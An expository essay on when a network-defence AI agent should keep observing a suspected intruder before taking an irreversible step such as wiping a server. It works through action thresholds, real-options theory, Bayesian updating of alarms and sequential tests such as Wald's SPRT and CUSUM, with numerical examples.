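# Should an AI agent watch an adversary before taking an irreversible defensive action?

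## The choice between acting early and waiting

A defender that suspects an attack can strike first or wait for better evidence. The choice is hard when its strongest response is irreversible, because a mistake in either direction may then be permanent. Doctors face a similar choice when a dangerous treatment works best if given before the diagnosis is certain. So do governments that plan for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles on sensor reports alone, before any incoming weapon has landed. AI agents, which act on computer systems instead of only advising a person, now face it too, most plainly in network defence. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) divides the response to a break-in into analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and assigns much of the planning and execution to agents built on large language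 models.

An agent guarding a company's network might see a file server make 25 logins to other machines within ten seconds. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) set their network-defence system's alarm at about that rate, because an intruder with a stolen password tends to try it on many machines quickly. They tuned the alarm to ignore routine batch jobs, but a misconfigured backup job could still trip it. The agent can wipe the server, which would remove any intruder but also destroy any data not copied elsewhere, or it can leave the server running and see what happens next.

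In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) tell organisations to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker. They warn that deliberate delay "can be dangerous", since the attacker may use the time to gain more access or break into other systems. They leave each organisation to decide how to strike the balance.

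### Two errors, and the evidence that separates them

A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way or intended. By itself, it wastes little more than someone's attention. It does serious damage when the defender acts on it, in this case by wiping a healthy server. A missed attack is a real attack that succeeds because the defender did not act in time.

Here, "attack" means the damaging step, such as encrypting the company's files for ransom, not the break-in that precedes it. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) uses "intrusion prevention" in a similar way. The defender tries to keep the attacker from reaching its goal, but accepts that the attacker may get into part of the network first. Watching can help the defender only because an intruder can be inside the network before the attack happens.

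Even good systems often raise false alarms and miss real attacks. Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested theirs on eight days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a team of testers staged break-ins. About 9 in every 100 intrusions the system reported were false alarms, and it missed about 13 in every 100 staged events. An agent that wiped a machine whenever the system reported an intrusion would regularly wipe machines needlessly and leave real intrusions alone. Vallabhaneni and colleagues also argue that security teams lose more money to wasted attention than to missed attacks. That may well be true over a year, because false alarms are so frequent, but it has little relevance to a single decision when the attack could shut the company down.

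The agent should watch for diagnostic evidence, meaning observations that are much more likely if the adversary is hostile than if it is harmless, or the reverse. Many alarming signs are not diagnostic. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since superseded, points out that even an accurate sign need not mean an incident, since human error can also crash a server or alter a critical file. The burst of logins is suspicious but weak evidence, because a faulty backup job would produce it too. If the same server then logged in with the account of an employee who left last year, that would be much stronger evidence of hostility, while a matching entry in the backup schedule would be evidence that the burst was harmless.

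Waiting for evidence also gives the adversary time to act. The hazard is the chance that a hostile adversary attacks during one period of waiting, which is separate from the chance that the adversary is hostile. An intruder who has reached the controls of the backup system may be minutes from encrypting everything, while one who has been quietly copying email for months may continue to do only that. In Hammar and Stadler's model, the intrusion begins at a random time, and the defender must infer whether it has begun from alerts and login attempts alone.

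A stopping rule determines when a defender should stop observing and commit to a decision. While watching, the defender can also take a containment step, which is a measure that lowers the hazard or the damage and that the defender can itself undo. For example, it can end a suspicious session and let the user log in again.

### Irreversibility comes in degrees

A defensive action is irreversible if nobody can undo its main effects, or if undoing them would be too burdensome. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how language-model agents can change course in the middle of a task, similarly counts an action as irreversible if no compensating step exists or if that step is too burdensome. It also separates the agent's beliefs, which the agent can always roll back, from the state of the world, which it can roll back only in part. For example, an agent that wipes a server to stop an intruder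 can later change its mind about the intruder, but doing so won't restore the data.

Without some such limit, "irreversible" would cover everything. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. As a last resort, Hammar and Stadler's defender can block all outside access to the network, which cuts off paying customers as well as the intruder. The operator can reopen the gateway in the morning but can't recover the business lost overnight. Most people would still call the block reversible and the wipe irreversible, though the difference is one of degree.

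*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far they can be undone. Actions in the first class, such as reading a log, have no outside effect. The agent can exactly restore the earlier state after actions in the second class, and can make good those in the third at a bounded and known cost. Actions in the fourth class need a person, an outside process or open-ended effort to repair, and those in the fifth can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Vallabhaneni and colleagues use only two classes. They count ending a live session as reversible, and wiping data, destroying a credential or disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although a technician can plug a machine back in. Disconnecting a machine would fit better in the fourth of the five classes, which includes changes to a system's availability.

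An action may be irreversible even if the agent has an undo command. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, an agent that already has the authority to write that state back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Even then, undoing the change can do harm. In one of their experiments, an agent created a database table, someone else added a row to it, and the agent's undo deleted the table. This returned the database to its original state but destroyed the other person's work. Restoring the wiped file server from a midnight backup has the same flaw, because any work saved after midnight would be lost.

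Defenders may also misjudge which of their actions they can reverse. Sufi, with an AI system's help, rated 148 software tools by how hard their actions are to undo. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools and were higher, meaning harder to undo, for 67 of the others. Sufi was the only reviewer and is also a coauthor, so this is weak evidence about which ratings were right, but it does suggest that defenders should check before an emergency whether they can undo an action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *Designing for Doubt* that a wrong irreversible action in a task of many steps can also limit the corrections still open to the agent. For instance, wiping a server may destroy evidence of how the intruder got in.

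Waiting can also cause permanent harm, although the considerations so far seem to favour it. If the intruder publishes the company's customer records, restoring a backup will not undo the disclosure. Writing about regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, it is worth paying to keep the option of preventing it later, but that sometimes every option, including precaution, risks irreversible harm. In environmental policy, concern about irreversible damage usually supports early action, which Sunstein calls "act, then learn". An agent about to wipe a server might cite the same concern as a reason to "wait and learn". Irreversibility alone therefore cannot settle the choice, and the defender also needs to know how large and how likely each loss is.

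### Preemption and prevention

Writers on war have long distinguished preemption, which is striking first because an attack is believed to be imminent, from prevention, which is striking first to stop a threat that may grow later, when no attack is imminent. Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967 are the usual example of preemption, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. The usual example of prevention is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a nuclear weapon. The political scientist Jack Levy treats the two as answers to different problems, because prevention responds to a shift in power that would leave the defender at a disadvantage in a later fight, rather than to an attack expected at any moment.

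The philosopher Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues instead that preemption differs from prevention in how certain the wrong is, not how soon it will come. In the terms above, Vergara's certainty concerns the probability that the adversary is hostile, and Levy's imminence concerns the hazard. Either can be high while the other is low. A defender may be almost sure of an enemy who will need a year to prepare, or quite unsure about a stranger who, if hostile, will attack within the minute.

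Vergara asks when a war is just, and certainty plausibly matters a great deal to that question. Imminence is the more useful dividing line for deciding whether to keep watching. Even a very suspicious defender usually has time for another look if the attack is a year away, but may not if it is a minute away. Wiping the file server while someone is loading encryption software onto it would be preemption, whereas wiping it because its old software might let an intruder in next year would be prevention. In the second case, the defender would normally have time to install an update instead.

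### A running example

Suppose the agent estimates a probability of p = 0.4 that the other party is hostile, meaning that it will eventually attack successfully if nobody stops it. A successful attack causes a loss of L = 100, in whatever unit the company uses. Acting against a harmless party causes a loss of C = 40. Acting in time against a hostile party prevents the whole loss from the attack and causes no other loss.

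For now the agent has only two options, to act at once or never to act.

| | Hostile (probability 0.4) | Harmless (probability 0.6) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | 40 | 24 |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 40 |

Acting now has an expected loss of 0.6 × 40 = 24, and never acting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40. A defender with only these two options therefore acts, even though it thinks the other party is probably harmless.

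The action threshold is the probability of hostility above which acting now costs less, on average, than never acting. It lies where the two average costs are equal:

(1 − p) × C = p × L, which gives p = C / (C + L) = 40 / 140 ≈ 0.286.

Medicine has used this calculation for decades. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) reviews the version that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for doctors, in which the threshold is 1 / (r + 1) and r is the harm from wrongly holding back divided by the harm from wrongly acting. Here r is 100 / 40 = 2.5, and the threshold is again 0.286. The formula explains why doctors act on slight suspicion in some cases and demand near-certainty in others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious spot on the lung. A doctor may treat malaria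 even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but wants to be almost sure of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for the spot, because the treatment is so toxic.

The losses in such a calculation are usually guesses, so Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability of an attack, p, and working out how large the loss from an attack must be, relative to the loss from a wrongful wipe, to justify acting. The ratio must exceed (1 − p) / p, which is 1.5 when p = 0.4. In this example, an attack would have to cause a loss of more than 60. The agent can therefore decide to act without knowing that the loss would be 100, as long as it knows the loss would be above that threshold.

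The least realistic number in the table is the zero cost of wiping a server that really is compromised, since a wipe destroys the server's contents whoever was using it. The zero is defensible if the company would have had to rebuild the server anyway, and Nelson and colleagues list rebuilding among the ordinary steps of recovery. If the wipe cost 40 whether or not the server was compromised, acting now would cost 40 on average, the same as never acting, and the threshold would rise from 0.286 to 0.4. The running example keeps the zero to make the later arithmetic easier to follow, but this makes early action look somewhat better than it often is.

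A larger omission is the option to watch before acting. Nixon and colleagues describe a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. They advise "watchful waiting", which means looking again if symptoms appear. This differs from never treating her, but a choice between only acting and not acting counts both policies as not acting. The threshold formula also has no term for the hazard, so it gives the same 0.286 for preemption, when a hostile party would attack within the minute, as for prevention, when it would attack within the decade.

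While the defender watches, it remains exposed to the hazard, but it may learn whom it is dealing with. The value of waiting is the expected reduction in loss from keeping the choice open until the defender knows more. In this example, that value can't exceed 24, the average loss from acting now, all of which comes from cases in which the defender wipes a harmless party's server.

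## Working out whether waiting is worth its risk

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, usually using the example of a company deciding whether to build a factory. Their theory of real options treats the freedom to postpone an irreversible decision as an asset that the decision-maker gives up by acting. It is named after financial options, such as the right, without the obligation, to buy a share later at a set price. A defender can use the theory's method, though some of its conclusions don't apply to defense.

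### What a decision-maker gives up by acting

The theory began with land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land, which is permanent, when nobody yet knows how much people will value the land later. Suppose a dam will turn out to be worth either 10 more than the untouched valley or 6 less, with equal chances. A planner who must decide before finding out will build the dam, for an average gain of 2. A planner who can wait will build it only if the news is good, for an average gain of 5. The chance to learn first is therefore worth 3, minus whatever the delay costs. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general version, which amounts to

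value of learning = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]).

B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits of preserving and of developing the land, and E is the average over everything the planner might learn. The difference is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

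In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), Pindyck considers a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 on average after subtracting the cost of the factory, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The firm should therefore wait, though it should build now if it had to choose between now and never. A defender who compares acting now only with never acting makes the same mistake as a firm that overlooks the option of building next year.

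Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once if the plant costs less than $642 or the chance of a price rise is above 0.88. In either case, the income lost by waiting outweighs the protection against a bad investment.

In *Real Options and Game Theory*, Weeds (2002) gives three conditions for waiting to have an option value: the future must be uncertain, the decision must be at least partly irreversible, and the decision-maker must be able to delay it. Fisher makes explicit a further condition, that the delay must bring information. A defender therefore gains nothing by waiting an hour if it will learn nothing new in that time.

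### The bad news principle

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a rule for deciding, in each period, whether to invest or wait. The investor should commit only if the loss from waiting one more period is greater than the chance that the next period's news would show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake.

The rule doesn't depend on good news, because an investor who receives it ends up investing whether or not they waited. In Pindyck's factory example, if the higher of the two possible prices were $250 instead of $150, building now would be worth $800 and waiting would be worth $886. Both figures are $500 higher than before, so the advantage of waiting is still $86. Economists call this the bad news principle, after the 1983 published version of Bernanke's paper.

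Evidence that a server is healthy could change an agent's decision to wipe it, while more proof of an intrusion would only confirm that decision. The agent should therefore check whatever could prove it wrong, such as the backup schedule, before looking for more signs of an intruder.

The principle can also justify waiting when every available commitment looks better than doing nothing. Bernanke imagines a country whose energy suppliers have just formed a cartel that may not last. Investors can buy energy-intensive or energy-saving machines, and either kind would earn something, while idle money earns nothing. They may still do best to buy neither until they know more about whether the cartel will survive, because the wrong machines would leave them permanently worse off.

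### The investor's threshold

The best-known result in the theory concerns how valuable a project should become before an investor pays for it. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a paper that reached its journal in 1986, derived it for projects such as a canal through the Everglades. The project's value, V, drifts up and down at random, by amounts proportional to its size, while its cost, I, stays fixed. The investor should wait until V reaches

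V* = β / (β − 1) × I.

In Pindyck's version of the model,

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² ).

In this formula, r is the interest rate on safe loans, and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income the finished project would bring, as a share of its value. An investor who waits goes without that income, so δ measures the cost of delay.

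Take an interest rate and a payout rate of 4% each, and a volatility of 20%. Then r − δ is zero, σ² is 0.04 and 2r/σ² is 2, which gives

β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = ½ + 1½ = 2.

The threshold is 2 / (2 − 1) = 2 times the cost, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Under the usual textbook rule, the investor would go ahead once it was worth more than it cost. Raising the volatility to 30% raises the multiple to about 2.8, because waiting helps the investor avoid larger losses. Raising the payout rate to 8% lowers it to about 1.4, because the investor gives up more income by waiting. As the payout rate grows without limit, the multiple falls towards 1, which is the textbook rule for an investor who must choose between investing now and never.

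Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made models of this kind standard in economics. For a defender, too, the chance to wait and learn raises the standard an irreversible action must meet, and harm from delay lowers it. The number 2 has no special meaning here and doesn't imply that the defender should be twice as sure.

### One period of watching

The file server has a 0.4 probability of being hostile. An attack would cause a loss of 100 and a wrongful wipe a loss of 40, so wiping the server now has an expected loss of 24. Suppose the agent can instead watch the server's traffic for one period before deciding, at a hazard of 0.1. At the end, it gets a signal that is positive in 90% of hostile cases and 10% of harmless ones. It wipes the server if the signal is positive and otherwise leaves it alone for good.

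| What happens | Probability | Loss | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, attacks during the watch | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 100 | 4 |
| Hostile, no attack yet, positive signal, agent wipes | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile, no attack yet, negative signal, attacks later | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.036 | 100 | 3.6 |
| Harmless, positive signal, agent wipes | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Harmless, negative signal | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 |

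The average costs add up to 10. Grouped by type of adversary, the same sum is

0.4 × (10 + 9) + 0.6 × 4 = 10.

The 10 inside the brackets is the average loss from a hostile party that attacks during the watch, the 9 is the loss from one that the signal misses, and the 4 is the loss from wiping a harmless party's server. The overall loss is 10 if the agent watches and 24 if it acts now, so the value of waiting is 14.

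This assumes that the agent should follow the signal. A positive signal raises the probability of hostility to 0.324 / (0.324 + 0.06), or about 0.84, and a negative one lowers it to 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.54), or about 0.06. The action threshold of 0.286 lies between these values, so the assumption holds.

Bernanke's rule also gives a net benefit of 14 from waiting. There is a 0.576 chance of a negative signal, which would show that wiping immediately would have been a mistake. That mistake would have lost 31.25 on average, since wiping would have lost 40 in most of these cases but saved 100 in a few. Multiplying 0.576 by 31.25 gives a benefit of 18 from avoiding the mistake. Subtracting the loss of 4 from attacks during the watch leaves 14.

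Economists have used the term "option value" both for the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, which is 18 here, and for the net value of waiting, which is 14. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the two. A defender deciding whether to wait needs the net value, because the 18 doesn't account for attacks that land while it watches.

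### The break-even hazard

The hazard is probably the number the agent knows least about. It can avoid estimating it exactly by working out how high the hazard would have to be before watching stopped being worthwhile. If h is the hazard, the two choices cost the same when

0.4 × [100h + 10(1 − h)] + 2.4 = 24.

The left side simplifies to 6.4 + 36h, so h = 17.6 / 36, or about 0.49. Each extra 0.1 of hazard adds 3.6 to the expected loss from watching. The agent should therefore keep watching unless a hostile party would have about an even chance, or more, of attacking within the period. The hazard is probably well below 0.49 for the quiet email thief, and may be above it for the intruder at the controls of the backup system.

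Better evidence raises the break-even hazard only a little. With a perfect signal, the agent's only losses would come from attacks during the watch, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 100h, or 40h. This equals the expected loss from acting now, 24, when h is 0.6. If h is higher, acting now has the lower expected loss, however good the evidence from watching would be.

The risk of waiting also depends on how long the signal takes to arrive. If the same signal took twice as long, with a hazard of 0.1 in each half of the wait, the chance of an attack before it arrived would be 0.19 and the expected loss from watching would be about 13.2. The agent would still do better to watch, but if two checks are equally informative, it should prefer the faster one.

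An agent that has the option to watch also needs to be more suspicious before it acts at once. With a hazard of 0.1 and a probability of hostility p, the expected loss is 4 + 15p from watching and 40 − 40p from acting now. An agent that can take a single look first should therefore act immediately only when p is above about 0.65, compared with 0.286 for an agent that must act now or never. The option of a second look would change the figures again.

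If wiping a compromised server also caused a loss of 40, the average loss would be 40 from acting now and about 23 from watching, so the value of waiting would rise from 14 to about 17.

### When no observation would change the decision

Suppose the signal were much weaker, positive in 55% of hostile cases and 45% of harmless ones. After a quiet period, the probability of hostility would be about 0.42 with a positive signal and 0.33 with a negative one. Both are above the action threshold of 0.286, so the agent would wipe the server either way. The signal would change its estimate but not its action, and so would have no value. The expected loss from watching would then be 28, made up of the same 24 from wrongful wipes and another 4 from attacks that landed in the meantime.

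A good signal can be just as useless to an agent that is already nearly sure. With the original 90% signal, an agent that starts with a probability of hostility above 0.8 will stay above the action threshold even after a negative result. If it starts below about 0.05, it will leave the server alone even after a positive result. Between 0.65 and 0.8, the signal could change the agent's decision, but not often enough to justify the exposure.

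An agent can therefore check whether watching makes sense before it starts. It can list the results it might see, work out what it would do after each, and skip the watching if it would always do the same thing. Bernanke similarly argues that investors have no reason to delay because of uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon. An agent that keeps watching a server because the situation is "unclear", without knowing what result would settle the question, may only be giving an intruder more time.

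### Where a defender differs from an investor

An investor who waits too long usually misses a profit, whereas a defender may suffer a loss that nobody can undo. Irreversibility counts in favour of waiting in Arrow and Fisher's problem because the planner who leaves the valley alone this year can still build the dam next year, but a defender has no such safe default. The OECD likewise notes in a chapter on cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible.

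The choice then depends heavily on how large the loss from an attack would be. With the hazard at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, acting now is better once that loss exceeds about 284. Above 600, even a negative signal would not make it safe to leave the server alone, because the threshold for acting would be lower than the roughly 0.06 probability that remains after a negative result. A company that could not survive an attack might therefore be right to wipe a server that another company should watch, even if both had seen the same logins.

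The defender's opportunity may also disappear. McDonald and Siegel allow for this by giving the project a constant chance of becoming worthless, which the investor should add to the rate at which it discounts the future. In the case with a threshold of 2, a 10% yearly chance of losing the project lowers the threshold to about 1.5. This is the closest their model comes to the hazard, and it also supports acting sooner when the opportunity may disappear. But the rest of their model assumes that the project's value changes gradually, so the investor can see the threshold coming and act on reaching it. An intruder can go from reading files to encrypting them in one step, so a rule to act "when the threat becomes serious enough" may trigger only once the attack is under way.

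Some business deadlines are fixed, such as Weeds's example of an oil lease, which lapses on a date the holder knows in advance and cannot change. When a rival can take the opportunity, the holder does not know the deadline, and it may depend on what the holder does. The defender's deadline is of this kind, since an intruder who notices being watched may attack early, and the hazard of 0.1 would then be too low. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, treat such unclear and shifting deadlines as one of the main differences between real and financial options.

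They also distinguish uncertainty from outside the firm, such as market demand, from uncertainty the firm can reduce through its own efforts, such as whether a new technology works. Pindyck's firm learns next year's widget price just by waiting, but a defender may learn very little that way and may have to look up the backup schedule or call the employee whose account is in use. Waiting and investigating for the same length of time carry the same hazard, but they can produce very different evidence.

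### Attacks at an unknown date

Most real options models treat a project's value as uncertain, but a defender is often more uncertain about when something will happen. In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda study a firm that wants to launch a product, at a cost it cannot recover, in a market that is growing but will start to shrink at an unknown date. The firm watches the hazard rate, which is the chance that the market will start to shrink in the next instant, given that it hasn't already.

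Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda find that greater uncertainty about when a market will turn can lead a firm to act sooner, whereas in the standard theory more uncertainty makes an investor wait longer. In their numerical example, the market turns on average at time 2. When the variance of that date rises from 5 to 40, the firm's best launch time falls from 0.58 to 0.2. Greater uncertainty about the date can make the market less likely to turn in the next instant, which gives the firm less reason to wait.

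The bad event in their model hurts a firm that has already committed. An attack instead hurts a defender that is still waiting, so a higher immediate hazard is a reason for the defender to act sooner. In both cases, the average date of the event is a poor guide. For example, the agent might face any of three kinds of intruder, each of which attacks in the tenth period on average if it is hostile.

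| When a hostile party attacks | Hazard in the first period | Cost of watching for one period | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the tenth period | 0 | 6.4 | 24 |
| With the same hazard in every period | 0.1 | 10 | 24 |
| Two times in three in the first period, otherwise in the 28th | 0.67 | 30.4 | 24 |

The agent should watch in the first two cases and act at once in the third. To work out which case it is in, it would need to know how many intruders of a given type attack on the first day. A report that they "typically take ten days" before they encrypt anything would not be enough.

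How much the agent learns from a quiet period also depends on when hostile parties attack. If they always attack in the tenth period, the agent learns nothing about whether the party is hostile from nine quiet periods. With a constant hazard, as Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda point out, the agent learns nothing about the date by waiting, because an attack is always as close as it was at the start. It does learn a little about hostility, since harmless parties never attack, and one quiet period lowers the probability that the party is hostile from 0.4 to 0.375. If two thirds of hostile parties attack immediately, one quiet period lowers it to 0.18, which is below the action threshold even before the agent looks at the signal. A quiet period is most informative in this third case, but to observe it the agent must accept a hazard at which it should already have acted.

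## Deciding how much evidence is enough

The agent in the running example starts with a 0.4 probability that the file server is hostile. Most warning systems are built to detect much rarer threats. When attacks are rare enough, even an excellent sensor produces mostly false alarms, so a defender needs a way to work out how much evidence would justify an irreversible action.

### What one alarm is worth

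Suppose the chance of an attack in any given period is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods without one. Over ten million periods, there would be about 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect about 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly when the probabilities are written as odds:

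odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is an attack, divided by its probability if there isn't. For this alarm it is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. Multiplying the initial odds of an attack, 1 to 99,999, by 990 gives about 1 to 101, or a probability of about 1%. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also gives an alarm, multiplying by 990 again gives odds of about 9.8 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

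Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, add the cost of each error. In the notation of the running example, a defender that must act now or never should act if

likelihood ratio > (C / L) × (1 − p) / p.

If the loss is 40 for a wrongful action and 100 for an attack, the agent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 to act on a threat with a prior probability of 1 in 100,000. One alarm is far too weak, but two independent alarms are enough, with a combined ratio of about 980,000. For the file server, the required ratio is only 0.6, because the agent already has enough reason to act if it can't watch first.

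The prior is often the least reliable number in the calculation. Standley and colleagues estimate from wars between states since 1816 that there is an 8.8% chance each year that someone attacks a NATO country. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 600,000 for any ten minutes. But an officer looking at a missile warning needs to know the probability of a nuclear attack, and nobody has ever attacked a nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons. The historical record is some evidence that this probability is small, but it isn't enough to tell whether it is one in a million or one in a billion.

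### When two sensors share a fault

The increase from 1% to 91% depends on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose instead that some faults trigger both sensors.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also trigger the second | Probability of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| Half | 2% |
| All | 1% |

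A very small overlap in the sensors' faults is enough to remove most of the extra evidence a second alarm would provide. Each sensor has a false alarm in only 1 period in 1,000, so two independent false alarms very rarely coincide, and even an uncommon shared fault soon becomes the most likely explanation for a double alarm.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) says that US intelligence agencies often ask for two independent means of detecting an event, a requirement called dual phenomenology. It warns that two messages may not be fully independent unless analysts understand where the errors in each come from. A satellite and a radar rely on different physics, but they may send their data through the same computer, which could introduce the same error into both messages.

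*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) treats sources that depend on one another as a single source, with one estimate of its credibility. It illustrates the method with the days before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, when US listening stations had stopped picking up radio signals from the Japanese carriers. Some analysts reported no sign that the fleet had left home. But in the model, silence has a probability of 0.8 whether the carriers are in home waters or crossing the open ocean, so it could not help distinguish between those two cases. It did count against some other locations, where the Americans expected more radio traffic.

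### Uncertainty about the prior itself

An analyst may also be unsure which hypothesis about the adversary is right. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, consider a US warning system whose operators have little data for estimating probabilities. The analyst has several hypotheses, each with its own probability of attack. After an alarm, the analyst updates the probability of each hypothesis, then the probability of attack under each, and combines these into an overall probability of attack.

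Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rival has a plan to attack. If it has one, the probability that it attacks on any given day is 1 in 1,000, and otherwise it never attacks. The average daily probability of an attack is again 1 in 100,000. An alarm from the 99% sensor raises the probability of a plan to about 2%, and the probability of an attack, if there is a plan, to about 50%. Multiplying the two gives a 1% probability of an attack, the same as before.

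A defender that had to decide at that moment could therefore ignore the split and use the 1%, but one with time for another check would need the split to know what to check. Proof that the plan exists would raise the probability of attack to 50%, and proof that it doesn't would reduce it to zero. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck ask how much this kind of uncertainty should matter when a mistake could start a nuclear war. At least in a calculation of average losses, it matters mainly because it affects how much the defender would gain from looking further.

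### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In the running example, the agent took one look and then decided. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets the number of looks depend on what the agent sees. After each observation, the agent multiplies all the likelihood ratios so far. It acts if the product reaches an upper boundary A, stands down if it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise looks again.

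Let α be the acceptable chance of acting against a harmless party, and β the acceptable chance of standing down against a hostile one. Wald's approximate boundaries are

A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α).

If the agent accepts a 0.1% chance of false action and a 1% chance of a missed attack, the upper boundary is A = 0.99 / 0.001 = 990 and the lower boundary is B = 0.01 / 0.999, or about 0.01. The file server's signal is positive in 90% of hostile cases and 10% of harmless ones, so each positive result multiplies the product by 9 and each negative result divides it by 9. Three positives in a row give 729, which is still below A, and a fourth gives 6,561, which is above it. Three negatives in a row give 1/729, which is below B. Since a positive and a negative cancel out, the agent acts once positives outnumber negatives by four and stands down once negatives outnumber positives by three.

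The test takes about five looks on average if the server is hostile and fewer than four if it is harmless. An agent that fixed the number of looks in advance would need eight to meet the same error targets. The sequential test does better than its targets, with error rates of about 0.015% and 0.14%, because the fourth positive raises the product well above 990.

Wald's boundaries do not depend on the prior. The upper boundary is a likelihood ratio of 990, the same as for the single alarm above, so a threat with a prior of 1 in 100,000 would still have a probability of only about 1% on reaching it. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a rule that stops only when the updated probability is high enough, which shifts both boundaries according to the prior. To be 99.9% sure of hostility, the agent would need four more positives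 than negatives for the file server and nine more for the rare threat.

The test also does not account for the hazard, because its 1% error rate covers only cases in which the agent wrongly stands down, not attacks that land while it is still looking. With a hazard of 0.1 per look, a hostile party has about a 40% chance of attacking before the test ends. In the running example, the average loss would be about 16, compared with 24 for acting immediately and 10 for a single look. Allowing a second look only after a negative first result would reduce the loss to about 9.2. An agent that habitually demands very low error rates, without comparing them with the hazard, may lose more by waiting than it gains from the added certainty.

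### When a harmless party turns hostile

Wald's test assumes that the other party has been either hostile or harmless all along. But an intruder can steal the password to an employee's account that has been harmless for years. If the agent kept a running total of the evidence, those years of normal behaviour would count heavily in the intruder's favour.

Statisticians call the problem of noticing such a switch quickest change detection. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a rule now known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The agent adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

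Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log likelihood ratio of the new observation).

It raises an alarm when the total, S, reaches a chosen height. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a study of radio signals, explains that S tends to drift downwards before the change, so without the reset it would have to climb all the way back before it could reveal the change.

Raising the height reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. The averages below are for the file server's signal, with the total at zero when the change occurs.

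| Lead of positives needed for an alarm | Readings between false alarms | Readings from the change to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,020 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9,220 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 83,030 | 6.1 |
| 8 | about 60 million | 9.8 |

Each extra step makes false alarms about nine times rarer and adds only 1.25 readings to the delay. This follows the pattern of a limit that Gary Lorden proved in 1971. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives it as

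average delay ≥ ln(γ) / D,

where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and D is the average evidence, in natural logarithms, that each observation supplies after the change. The limit holds approximately when γ is large.

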